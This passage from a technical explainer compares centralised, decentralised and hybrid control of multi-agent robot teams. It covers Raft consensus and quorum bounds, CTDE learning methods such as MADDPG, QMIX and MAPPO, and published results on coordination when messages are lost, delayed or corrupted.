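of the time. Their joint availability is 99.9975%, so the robots go without instructions for about 13 minutes a year instead of 44 hours. For comparison, four or more of the ten independent robots in the earlier example were down at once for 16 minutes a year. A third dispatcher would reduce the 13 minutes to about four seconds. The access point and the power supply need spares as well, or they will dominate the total.

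This calculation assumes the spare takes over instantly. At an hour per repair, each dispatcher fails about 44 times a year. If the spare takes 30 seconds to notice and step in, the robots wait another 22 minutes a year, which is longer than the 13 minutes when both dispatchers are down. So a faster takeover would help more than a third machine.

A spare dispatcher also cannot always tell whether a silent main dispatcher has crashed or the cable between them has broken. If the cable has broken and the spare takes over, both dispatchers command the same robots and may send two of them through the same door from opposite sides. If the spare waits and the main dispatcher has crashed, the warehouse stops. Designers therefore use at least three servers and let a majority decide which one is in charge.

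A widely used method for this is Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, designed to be easier to understand than its predecessor, Paxos. In outline, it works as follows:

1. One server is the leader and makes the decisions. It regularly sends messages to the others, the followers, to show that it is running.
2. If a follower receives nothing for a set time, it becomes a candidate, opens a new numbered term and asks the other servers for their votes. The waiting times vary at random so that two followers rarely do this together.
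3. Each server has one vote per term. A candidate with votes from a majority becomes the new leader.
4. The leader records each decision in a log and copies it to the followers. The decision is final once a majority of the servers have stored it.

The log preserves robot 7's report of a fallen pallet when the dispatcher restarts. If the report is in the log, a majority of the servers hold it, and the voting rules prevent a server with an outdated log from becoming leader. If every move carries the term number of the leader that sent it, the robots can also ignore moves from a former leader that is still sending them.

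### How many servers it takes

The number of servers that must agree before a decision counts is called a quorum, a word that Blanton (2026), in a university lecture on Raft, traces to the law on meetings. Suppose there are $n$ servers and up to $f$ of them may crash. The others must be able to decide without waiting for the crashed ones, so a quorum can have at most $n - f$ members. Any two quorums must also share at least one server, because otherwise two groups could make contradictory decisions without either finding out. Two groups of $n - f$ servers overlap in at least

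$$2(n - f) - n = n - 2f$$

servers. This is at least one when $n \ge 2f + 1$. Three servers can therefore survive one crash, and five can survive two.

A crashed server is silent, but one with corrupted memory, or one under an attacker's control, may send different answers to different servers. Engineers call this an arbitrary or Byzantine fault. An overlap of one server is no longer enough, since that server may be the faulty one and may support both decisions. The overlap has to contain at least $f + 1$ servers so that at least one of them is sound:

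$$n - 2f \ge f + 1, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 3f + 1.$$

Raft handles only server crashes. Tolerating one server that behaves arbitrarily, for example by sending conflicting messages, takes four servers in total. Each quorum then has three members, so any two quorums share at least two servers, at most one of which is faulty. Digital signatures reduce the number of servers needed only if the servers can also rely on messages arriving within a known time.

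Quorums also determine what happens when a network splits. If one of three servers is cut off, the other two are still a majority and carry on, electing a new leader if necessary. The isolated server must stop making decisions even if it was the leader, because it cannot detect whether the others have crashed or have elected a replacement. Robots that can reach only that server will stop too, even though it still works. If a group of four splits evenly, neither half has the three votes it needs, and the whole team stops. Because it needs three votes, a group of four can survive only one crash, the same as a group of three.

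### What backups cannot fix

Agents that run copies of the same program share its mistakes. In Cao's 300-robot simulation, a competing scheduler relied on local rules for how robots give way to each other. Its output began to collapse after about 30 hours and was close to zero at around 42 hours, because the rules could not undo the deadlocks that had built up. It finished less than 40% of the tasks.

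No server had crashed, so a measure of availability would not have detected the problem. A backup with the same rules and an exact copy of the log would presumably have ended up in the same deadlock. Voting would not have helped either, because all the servers would have agreed. The remedy was a better program, since Cao's planner completed all the same tasks under the same disturbances.

Shared faults also reduce the benefit of redundancy, as they did for the ten separate robots. If only a tenth of each dispatcher's downtime comes from bugs that stop both at once, the pair is down for about 4.4 hours a year instead of 13 minutes. A fallback planner with different code would avoid some of these failures, but someone would have to write and maintain it.

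Backup dispatchers cannot help a robot whose own radio has failed, because they would have to reach it through that radio. A central planner can cover short losses of contact by sending several moves in advance and adjusting the plan when a robot falls behind. Cao tested this by simulating lost status updates, late starts and two-minute pauses of the kind a person in the way might cause. For groups of 50 robots, changing which robots go first cut the average time to finish from 793 to 648 seconds. But a robot that stays out of contact eventually runs out of planned moves, and then it needs its own policy to continue.

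Backup servers do not help when demand exceeds the coordinator's capacity. Only the leader makes decisions, so adding servers does not speed up planning, and it slows planning slightly because the leader waits for a majority to store each decision. According to Cao, some traditional scheduling methods take tens of seconds once there are dozens of tasks, and backups running them would be just as slow.

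Cao's planner keeps up by planning jointly for as few robots as possible. It looks for groups of robots whose next moves would block one another in a circle, plans for each group together, and routes the rest one at a time. These groups rarely exceeded 20 robots, even in the fleet of 300. A fleet too large for this method needs several coordinators working at once, each controlling some of the robots.

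## The case for decentralised execution

A planner that works on small groups of robots can keep up with a large fleet, but every robot still depends on it for its next moves. With decentralised execution, each robot carries its own policy and can act without waiting for instructions. The robots' moves still have to fit together, so the team must learn to coordinate before deployment.

Letting each robot learn alone rarely achieves this. Suppose robot 3 enters a crossing twice after making identical observations. It gets through the first time but collides the second time because robot 7 also moved. Robot 3's own record shows the same move earning two different rewards, with nothing to explain the difference. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) gives an example of how quickly this noise can grow. $N$ agents each choose between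 two actions, initially with equal probability, and the team scores only if all of them choose the same one. The probability that learning from a single trial moves the policies in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$, so each added agent halves it.

In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the learning algorithm can reduce the noise by using information that the robots will not have during execution. Some methods use this information to score each robot's choices, and others use it to work out how much each robot's choices contribute to the team.

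### A critic that exists only during training

Some CTDE methods train a critic alongside each robot's policy, or actor. Lowe and colleagues' method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), gives the critic everyone's observations and moves but gives each actor only its own observations. For the ten warehouse robots, with one critic for the whole team, it works like this:

1. The robots move around a simulated warehouse. The simulator stores what each robot observed and did, the team's reward, and what happened next.
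2. The critic $Q(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_{10})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ holds all the robots' observations, learns to predict the team's total future reward. Training shrinks the squared difference between its prediction and the target
$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(\mathbf{x}', a'_1, \dots, a'_{10}).$$
Here $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, $\mathbf{x}'$ holds the next observations, and $a'_1$ to $a'_{10}$ are the moves the actors would make next. $Q'$ is an older copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady.
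3. Each actor shifts towards moves that the critic scores highly. In the basic version of the method, the direction of the shift is
$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\; Q(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_{10})\right],$$
where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of robot $i$'s actor and $J$ for the expected total reward. The score uses information from all ten robots, but the policy $\pi_i$ takes only robot $i$'s own observation $o_i$.
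4. After many rounds of steps 1 to 3, engineers discard the critic and install each actor on its robot.

MADDPG itself uses a variant of the formula in step 3 for continuous actions such as speeds.

The critic can account for the collision at the crossing because robot 7's move is one of its inputs. Given all ten robots' moves, the chance of each outcome stays the same even as their policies change during training.

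In MADDPG, Lowe and colleagues gave each agent its own critic because the agents could have opposing goals. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) says that a cooperative team can share one critic. It adds that few researchers still use MADDPG itself, although many have adopted its centralised critic.

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) is a later method with such a critic. Its critic estimates how well the team can expect to do from its present situation. The learning algorithm compares this estimate with what then happened, and the difference is the advantage, $A$, which is positive if things went better than expected. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the quantity that each agent's policy then maximises:

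$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the new probability of the agent's move divided by its old probability, and "clip" keeps it between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the objective gives no extra reward for making a good move more than 1.2 times as likely in one update. This discourages abrupt changes in a policy, which helps when nine other policies are adapting to it.

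Training with a centralised critic does not always lead agents to the best joint actions. In the Climb Game, which Bhustali and colleagues use as a test, two agents each pick one of three actions without knowing the other's choice. The best pair of actions scores 11, but an agent that departs from it alone can cost the team 30 points. A safer pair scores 7. A method with a centralised critic usually settled on the safer pair, and MAPPO also failed to reach the best score. Under these methods, the agents update their policies separately, and neither gains by switching first. A single policy that chose both actions together found the best pair every time.

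### Splitting the team's value

Other methods have no separate actor. A network estimates the value of every available action, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. For a whole team, that would mean comparing 9.8 million joint actions at every tick, and a dispatcher would have to do it. Value factorisation replaces the single large function with a small one for each robot. It works if every robot's own best move is also its part in the best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max (IGM):

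$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_{10}} Q_{10}(h_{10}, a_{10})\Big).$$

$Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the team's value and $Q_i$ is robot $i$'s value. When the condition holds, each robot compares only its own five moves, so the ten robots need 50 comparisons in total and no dispatcher.

The simplest way to satisfy it is to make the team's value a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assume that

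$$Q_{\text{tot}} = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + \dots + Q_{10}(h_{10}, a_{10}).$$

Value decomposition networks (VDN) predict the team's total value as the sum of ten terms, one from each robot's network. Each robot can raise the total only through its own term, so when every robot maximises its own term, the result is the same as if a central controller had maximised the sum. Training uses only the team's reward. The error in the predicted total passes back through the sum into all ten networks, which gradually learn each robot's share of the value without a designer defining it.

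A sum is a narrow assumption. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, allows any combination that never falls when an individual value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every robot } i.$$

A sum also satisfies this rule, as Amato notes, so QMIX covers every case that VDN does. QMIX combines the individual values with a mixing network and enforces the rule by not allowing that network's weights to be negative. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the simulator, so robot 3's value can count for more when the robot is at a busy crossing. Engineers can discard the mixing network after training, so the robots don't have to carry any of these extra networks.

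Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a table of team rewards for two agents, here two robots:

| | Robot 2 picks A | Robot 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 picks A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 picks B** | 1 | 8 |

B is the better action for each robot whatever the other does. QMIX can represent the table exactly if each robot values A at 0 and B at 1, and the mixing network turns two zeros into 0, a zero and a one into 1, and two ones into 8. The network's output never falls when either input rises, as QMIX requires. No sum of the two robots' values can represent the table exactly. The closest sum gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, so both robots still pick B, but they value the result at 6.5 instead of 8.

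That error matters when the team plans ahead. In a two-step version of the game, agent 1 first chooses between this table and another in which every combination pays 7. VDN estimated the value of the first table at about 6.5, so it chose the second and scored 7. QMIX estimated the first table's value correctly and scored 8.

Rashid and colleagues also tested their method, QMIX, on 14 small StarCraft II battles with up to 27 units, each acting only on what it could observe nearby. QMIX won more often, averaged over the battles, than VDN, independent learners and a method with a centralised critic.

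These methods can even beat a central controller that learns directly. The inclusion argument concerns the best possible policies, which a learning algorithm may not find. Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents on maze tasks, and the fully centralised learner consistently failed on some fairly simple ones. One agent learned something useful, and the other then learned to do nothing, because its exploration got in the first one's way and lowered the reward. VDN did much better than both central and independent learning. In the Climb Game, by contrast, only the policies that chose both actions together reliably found the best pair.

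### When the best choice depends on the other's choice

QMIX cannot represent a task exactly if an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at the same moment. The two robots at two doors are an example, since each robot's better door is whichever one the other does not take. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests several methods on a harder case:

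| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks C** | −12 | 0 | 7.9 |

The best joint action is for both agents to pick A, which scores 8, but the team scores −12 if only one of them does. Against a partner that chooses at random, A scores −5.3 on average, B −4 and C −1.4. If training gives all nine combinations equal weight, the closest monotonic fit assigns −8 to every combination that includes A, the average of one 8 and four −12s. Both agents then prefer C, and the team scores 7.9.

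QMIX missed the best joint action in the paper's test. The mistake loses almost nothing in this table, but a similar one in the Climb Game loses 4 points out of 11.

One remedy is to give promising joint actions more weight in training. The paper's method, POW-QMIX, trains an extra network to estimate the value of every joint action and uses it to identify those that may be best. POW-QMIX found the pair of As, as did two other methods, but a variant with a different weighting did not.

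In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove the rule that the team's value must never fall when an agent's own value rises. Without it, the mixing network can predict every reward perfectly while the agents' own values point to the wrong actions, and purely random exploration does not steer learning away from such solutions. Hu and colleagues prove that these solutions are unstable when agents explore as they usually do in practice, mostly taking the action they currently rate highest and occasionally trying another. A small disturbance then sends learning away from the wrong solutions, while solutions that satisfy IGM are stable. In their experiments, QMIX without the restriction found the best joint actions in small payoff-table games and did better than restricted methods on harder benchmarks. The proof covers only single-step games with one best joint action, so the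 evidence for longer tasks is only experimental.

### No coordinator to lose

Advocates value decentralised policies mainly for how they should behave when part of the system fails. Ding and Pournaras (2026) make this argument for power grids, water networks and transport in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*. They warn that a system with a central controller may collapse if that controller fails or an attacker takes it over.

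The main example offered for decentralised execution is a city's traffic signals. The controller at each intersection observes its own queues, arriving vehicles and waiting times, and perhaps which lights are green at neighbouring intersections, then decides whether to switch its lights or extend the current phase. If a controller or communication link fails, the neighbours can carry on with their local observations and whatever messages still arrive. The city would then lose performance roughly in proportion to the damage, which engineers call graceful degradation. Local controllers can also respond at once, while a central controller would have to collect data from every intersection, compute a plan and send it back, which takes longer in a larger city.

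Ding and Pournaras argue from the structure of these systems and report no experiments. Two of their points need little testing, namely that a coordinator's failure can't disable a team that has no coordinator, and that a policy using only local observations doesn't have to wait for messages over a network.

The claim that local faults stay local is less secure. A failed controller does not disable its neighbours, but its traffic still reaches them and may create conditions that their training did not include. Ding and Pournaras themselves describe how trouble at one intersection changes the flow upstream and downstream, and how an intersection that clears its own queue too aggressively can push congestion onto the next. Experiments that make one member fail on purpose can measure how well a trained team copes.

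Separate agents may also fail to notice that a teammate has gone. In the StarCraft battles, units observe only living teammates within a fixed distance, so they cannot tell a dead teammate from a distant one and must follow the same policy in both cases. A dispatcher would at least notice that a robot's reports had stopped.

### Policies that stop learning

Policies from centralised training are usually fixed at deployment, because the simulator and central learner used to train them are not available in the field. If a warehouse changes its layout, its robots keep acting as though the old layout were still in place. Malucelli, Domini and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor-Based Decentralized Training Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit centralised training with avoiding a single point of failure at run time, but object that it leaves agents unable to adapt to new conditions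 or tasks.

They propose that agents keep learning with help from their neighbours, and test three ways of doing it:

- In neighbour averaging, an agent mixes the average of its neighbours' network parameters into its own.
- In neighbour consensus, an agent periodically copies the network of whichever neighbour has recently earned the most reward.
- In experience sharing, an agent adds some of its neighbours' stored experiences to its own and learns from both.

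Four simulated agents had to collect scattered items as quickly as possible, each exchanging information with its two nearest neighbours. Averaging and experience sharing performed about as well as centralised training, while consensus did no better than agents that learned alone. The ranking stayed the same when the learned policies ran with 8, 16 and 32 agents. Messages took up less than 25 MB with up to ten neighbours, and experience sharing needed the least.

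This is good evidence that neighbours can replace a central learner on a simple task. It does not yet show that the agents can adapt, because the task never changed while they were learning. MAPPO's last place in the comparison is also a reason for caution, because each method trained for only 50 episodes, and a method that needs more experience would look worse than it is.

Learning in the field also brings back the credit assignment problem, without a critic to help solve it. Ding and Pournaras, who want both training and execution to be decentralised, acknowledge this. If a road stays congested, a signal controller cannot easily tell whether the cause is its own timing, too many cars released by the intersection upstream, or a full road ahead, so it may adjust its timing wrongly. They suggest that agents exchange compact information with the neighbours that affect them and estimate what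 would have happened had one of them acted differently. When learning or communication becomes unreliable, agents should make smaller policy changes, rely on trusted local information, or temporarily act more cautiously. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work in a real traffic network, and a controller that experiments with live traffic can cause jams that a fixed one would not.

### The same network in every robot

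Decentralised execution also does not remove errors that the robots share. Teams often use one network for all members, because it has fewer parameters to train and each robot's experience helps the others. Sunehag and colleagues found that sharing parameters also prevents one agent from learning to do little while another does the work.

Shared parameters make the team "agent invariant" (Sunehag and colleagues' term), meaning that if two agents swap observations, they also swap actions. The two robots had this difficulty at the two doors. The usual remedy is to add an identifier, such as a robot's number or role, to each robot's observations.

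The identifier lets robots take different roles, but they still share one network. If a shiny new floor makes that network misclassify open aisles as blocked, all ten robots will stop in a common-cause failure.

Training several different policies would reduce the risk. Lowe and colleagues give each agent a collection of $K$ sub-policies and pick one at random for every training episode, so that agent $i$ maximises its average reward over the whole collection:

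$$J_e(\mu_i) = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \text{unif}(1, K)}\left[R_i\right].$$

Here $\mu_i$ is agent $i$'s collection of sub-policies, and $R_i$ is its total reward when it uses sub-policy $k$. The paper introduced these collections mainly for competitive games, where a policy that has met only one version of its opponents may fail when they change, and reports that they made policies more robust. A fleet could instead install different sub-policies on different robots, so that one flaw disables only some of them. This would require training and maintaining all $K$ sub-policies. The protection would also be partial, because sub-policies trained in the same simulator all miss whatever it left out. If it had no shiny floors, for example, none of them has learned to handle one.

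### What stays central

The San Francisco blackout showed that a fleet can make every driving decision on board and still depend on central services. Decentralised execution removes the coordinator from moment-to-moment decisions, but the central trainer, the update server and the support staff remain.

The robots can keep working without the trainer, but any flaw it introduces goes into every policy it produces, and a faulty update reaches the whole fleet. Updating two robots first and the other eight a week later limits the damage, but for that week the fleet runs two versions that may not coordinate well.

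Centralised training also requires someone to collect everyone's data, which Ding and Pournaras consider a serious obstacle in infrastructure. The operators of substations and small local grids may be unable to share detailed records, which can be sensitive and expensive to gather. Ding and Pournaras propose that neighbours instead exchange summaries of what they have learned, which would remove the central trainer too. This would not replace human help. When no one answers a request for help, the most direct protection is a policy that can still bring the robot or car to a safe place, as China's new standard for automated cars is meant to ensure.

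### Hubs that nobody designed

Many teams let their members exchange messages, and some learn during training whom to message. Such a team has no designated coordinator, but it can still come to depend on a few links. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted messages in a StarCraft team of nine agents that used T2MAC, a learned communication system. About 30% of the channels between pairs of agents, or roughly eleven of 36, carried nearly 70% of the traffic.

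Ma and colleagues think that training stops too early, at a pattern that works well enough, and never explores the alternatives. Their remedy, DMAC, attacks the team during training:

1. A second set of trained agents, the adversary, decides at every step which channels to block. Its reward rises as the team's reward falls, but every blocked channel counts against it. It therefore learns to find the few channels that matter most.
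2. The team's communication system trains again while the adversary blocks those channels, so it has to find other ways to share information.

They then tested the team against two attacks on the content of its messages. One used an attacker that had learned to mislead the team as effectively as possible, and the other replaced messages with random ones. The table gives the share of StarCraft battles won. I2C is another learned communication system, and AME is a rival defence that combines the results from several random subsets of the messages.

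| Team | No attack | Learned attack | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC | 81.2% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| T2MAC with AME | 82.2% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| T2MAC retrained with DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| I2C | 76.9% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| I2C retrained with DMAC | 79.4% | 58.3% | 66.4% |

Without a defence, bad messages cut T2MAC's wins by about two thirds. Retraining recovered more than half of that loss under the learned attack and slightly improved the team's results when nobody attacked it. The results were similar in three other simulated tasks, including one in which ten cars had to cross a road junction without colliding. Retraining also spread messages more evenly across channels. In StarCraft, T2MAC's busiest channel fell from 47.3 to 42.5 on the paper's frequency measure and its quietest rose from 8.2 to 15.2, while the average hardly changed.

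Even after retraining, the team lost about 23 percentage points under the learned attack, so its members still depended heavily on one another's messages. It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the more even traffic. Practice with missing messages could by itself teach agents to rely less on any message, even if the hubs remained. The tests altered messages instead of cutting channels, so they are a better guide to sabotage or faulty sensors than to a dead radio.

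## The case for mixed control, and what happens when communication fails

Robots that never share information are unaffected when a radio link fails, but they don't benefit from the link while it works. Robots that take every move from a dispatcher do benefit, but they have no policy of their own to fall back on if the link fails. Advocates of mixed control want a team that uses shared information when it arrives and can manage without it.

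Ordinary training does not prepare a team for lost messages. A network that received every message during training has had no practice at acting without one, and when a message is missing it can do worse than if it ignored its teammates altogether.

### One policy for any state of the network

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the name hybrid execution for this aim, along with a formal model. They extend the Dec-POMDP with a communication matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ receives agent $j$'s observation at a given step. For three robots it might be

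$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are 1 because every robot always has its own observation. Robots 1 and 3 have a poor link, perhaps because a row of shelves stands between them. If every other entry were 0, the robots would be fully separate. If every entry were 1, each robot would have the whole team's observations, which Santos and colleagues call fully centralised execution. Even then the team needs no central coordinator and depends only on the links.

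The agents do not know $C$ in advance. The designer's goal is a policy with a high average return over all the conditions the team might meet:

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{C \sim \mu}\left[J(\pi; C)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the unknown distribution of communication matrices. An engineer who knew that the links would always work 90% of the time could simply train for that. Hybrid execution is for teams whose links may be perfect in the morning and nearly useless in the afternoon.

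### How a blank can mislead a robot

The two robots at the two doors show how a missing message does harm. Robot 2 always takes the right door. A pallet blocks the left door on one trip in ten, and only robot 2 can see whether it is there. On each trip, robot 2 sends robot 1 a 1 for "clear" or a 0 for "blocked". Suppose robot 1 scores 1 for driving through a clear left door, 0.8 for following robot 2 through the right door, and 0 for driving up to the pallet. Without messages, robot 1's best policy is always to go left, which scores 0.9 on average. If every message arrives, it averages $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$.

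Now suppose that messages arrive with probability $p$ and that the software enters a zero when nothing arrives. A robot that trained on perfect communication takes the zero to mean "blocked" and chooses the slow route. Its average score is

$$0.98p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 + 0.18p,$$

which is below 0.9 whenever fewer than about 56% of messages arrive. A robot that had learned to go left when it received nothing would average $0.9 + 0.08p$, and so would never do worse than a robot without a radio.

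Santos and colleagues found the same effect in trained teams. In one of their tasks, SpreadXY-2, two agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. One agent observes both agents' positions along the x-axis, and the other observes them along the y-axis, so neither can locate itself fully without the other. In each test episode, the experimenters drew the probability that a message arrives at random between 0 and 1. They compared four approaches:

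- agents that use only their own observations;
- agents that trained on everyone's observations and receive zeros in place of missing ones;
- agents that trained while the simulator randomly deleted messages, a technique called message dropout;
- agents that trained on everyone's observations and fill in missing ones with predictions, a method called MARO.

The table gives average returns for agents trained with QMIX. Higher is better, so the best negative return is the one closest to zero.

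| Task | Own observations only | Full information, zeros for gaps | Message dropout | Prediction (MARO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadXY-2 | −177.8 | −201.2 | −157.2 | −145.7 |
| SpreadXY-4 (two teams of two) | −1,132.6 | −1,146.4 | −1,024.6 | −850.0 |
| HearSee | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.2 | −28.8 |
| SpeakerListener | −24.9 | −40.5 | −25.2 | −25.1 |
| Foraging | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Agents trained on perfect communication came last in every row, though in SpreadXY-4 the difference between them and the agents without messages is within the margin of error. The most telling case is SpeakerListener, where agents did as well with only their own observations as with any other method. Shared information therefore didn't help, yet training on it still made the team much worse once messages went missing.

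The pattern depends on the learning algorithm. When agents learned HearSee by independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately learns the value of its own actions, the full-information agents scored −64.0 and the agents without messages scored −114.5. A policy trained on perfect communication therefore only sometimes does worse than one trained without communication.

For agents trained with message dropout, Santos and colleagues added a flag to each entry showing whether it was missing. This raised the return in SpreadXY-2 only slightly, from −157.2 to −154.5.

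### Filling the gaps with predictions

MARO goes further and replaces the missing entry with an estimate:

1. In the simulator, the agents learn policies that take everyone's observations as input.
2. At the same time, a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of what it has received, learns to predict how each observation will change by the next step. Adding the predicted change $\Delta_t$ to the present observations gives the next ones: $o_{t+1} = o_t + \Delta_t$.
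3. After training, each agent carries its own copy of this network. It uses a teammate's real observation when that arrives and the predicted one when it doesn't, and each prediction feeds into the next.

A warehouse robot with such a network could lose contact with robot 7 as it enters an aisle and still estimate where robot 7 should be three ticks later. But each robot's estimates depend on which messages it received. Robots 3 and 7 may therefore have different estimates of the same crossing, and their moves may then conflict, which could not happen if both had complete information.

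Across six tasks and four learning algorithms, MARO matched or beat every alternative in 22 of 24 combinations. One of the two exceptions was QMIX on a foraging task, in which two agents with a short range of sight must collect food together on a 15-by-15 grid. MARO scored 0.44, below both message dropout (0.58) and agents that used only their own observations (0.55). Santos and colleagues think the policies suffered because they had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions. When the researchers also deleted messages during MARO's training and replaced them with predictions, its score rose to 0.60.

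That combination made MARO worse in some tasks, so the MARO paper treats it as a setting to tune for each task. Message dropout alone is also risky. In the same foraging task with MAPPO as the learning algorithm, agents that trained with it scored 0.02, against 0.36 for agents that used only their own observations. Engineers need to test whether deleting messages during training makes a team robust.

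The 22 out of 24 result should also be discounted somewhat. Santos and colleagues left out several standard tasks in which sharing observations brought no benefit even over perfect links, so their set overstates how often communication matters. At the first step of each episode, every message got through, which gave the predictor a correct starting point. No task had more than four agents. In the journal version (2025), they list larger teams and corrupted messages as future work.

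### When most messages are lost

Predictions get worse the longer they run without a real observation to correct them. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) found in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* that MARO's returns collapsed once fewer than about 40% of messages arrived. Trained with MAPPO, MARO scored −24.4 in HearSee when every message arrived, −35.9 when a fifth did and −102.6 when none did.

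They blame the way the predictor learns. It gives every example equal weight, including the random moves that agents make while exploring and habits they have since dropped. Their version gives each example the weight

$$w_t = \max(0,\, 1 + \lambda \hat{A}_t)$$

The weight on each move in the network's prediction training depends on the critic's advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$, with $\lambda$ setting how strongly the estimate counts, and the weights are then rescaled across the batch. This puts more weight on predicting moves that agents will still make after training. With no messages, the method scored −37.5 on HearSee, and the return on SpreadXY-4 improved from −1,264.4 to −1,133.6. In the other two of the five tasks that did not show this collapse, both versions scored about the same with no messages as with all of them, so those tasks could not separate the methods.

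A fleet operator may already have a team trained on perfect communication and not want to retrain it. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Herald, an add-on that runs on each receiving agent and leaves the original policies unchanged. One part keeps a running summary of each teammate from the messages that got through. A second predicts each missing message, with a confidence that controls how much the policy relies on the prediction. A third rejects messages that do not fit the expected pattern or the rest of the team's messages.

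Herald learns by imitation. It trains to reproduce what the agents would have received and done with perfect links, which is possible because a simulator can run the same moment with and without message loss. It first learns from 240 recorded games with artificial losses. Then it plays 240 more itself, because its own mistakes lead the team into situations that the recorded games did not contain.

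The tests used five StarCraft battles in which each message had an independent 90% chance of being lost. The average run of consecutive losses on a link is $1/(1-p)$ steps, where $p$ is now the loss rate, so a teammate went silent for ten steps at a time on average. The table gives the percentage of battles won. MATCH is another method that predicts missing messages.

| Battle | All messages | Herald | MATCH | MARO | Last message reused | Lost messages skipped | No messages |
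|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z (3 agents) | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
| 2s3z (5 agents) | 80.8 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
| 8m (8 agents) | 81.8 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| corridor (6 agents) | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 |
| 5m_vs_6m (5 agents) | 39.3 | 30.1 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 |

Averaged over the five battles, the team kept 92.1% of its perfect-link win rate with Herald, compared with 76.7% with MATCH and 64.2% with MARO. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MATCH and MARO because they were designed to train together with the policies, but here they had to work with an already trained team, as Herald does.

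Skipping lost messages beat having no communication in every battle, so even one message in ten helped. A bad guess at the missing data, however, could be worse than no communication. This happened in 5m_vs_6m with both MARO and reusing the last message, and in four of the five battles when the team's own internal model guessed the missing data. The confidence attached to each prediction is meant to guard against this, and removing the training for it lowered Herald's win rate in corridor.

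In the same battle, the team sometimes won more often when an attacker injected messages with 10 of their 33 fields altered than when there was no attack. Nine in ten messages were missing, so a message that was two-thirds right still added information.

### When messages arrive late

A message can also arrive after the moment it describes. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, studied delays of one to five steps. They start from the observation that a late message does harm only if it leads the receiver to act differently from how it would have acted on a current one. Let $\Delta_t$ measure the difference between the receiver's action probabilities in the two cases at step $t$ (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them). Then the return lost through delay is at most

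$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_t}\,\right],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, in one step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The bound is loose. The difference between any two returns can never exceed $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the formula tells an engineer something new only when the expected sum is below one. It is more useful as a guide to which late messages matter. News that robot 7 was waiting in a side aisle three ticks ago is harmless if robot 3 would have driven on either way.

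Their method, CDCMA, gives each teammate's messages a score:

$$c = (\text{gain over no message}) - \lambda\,(\text{cost of the delay}).$$

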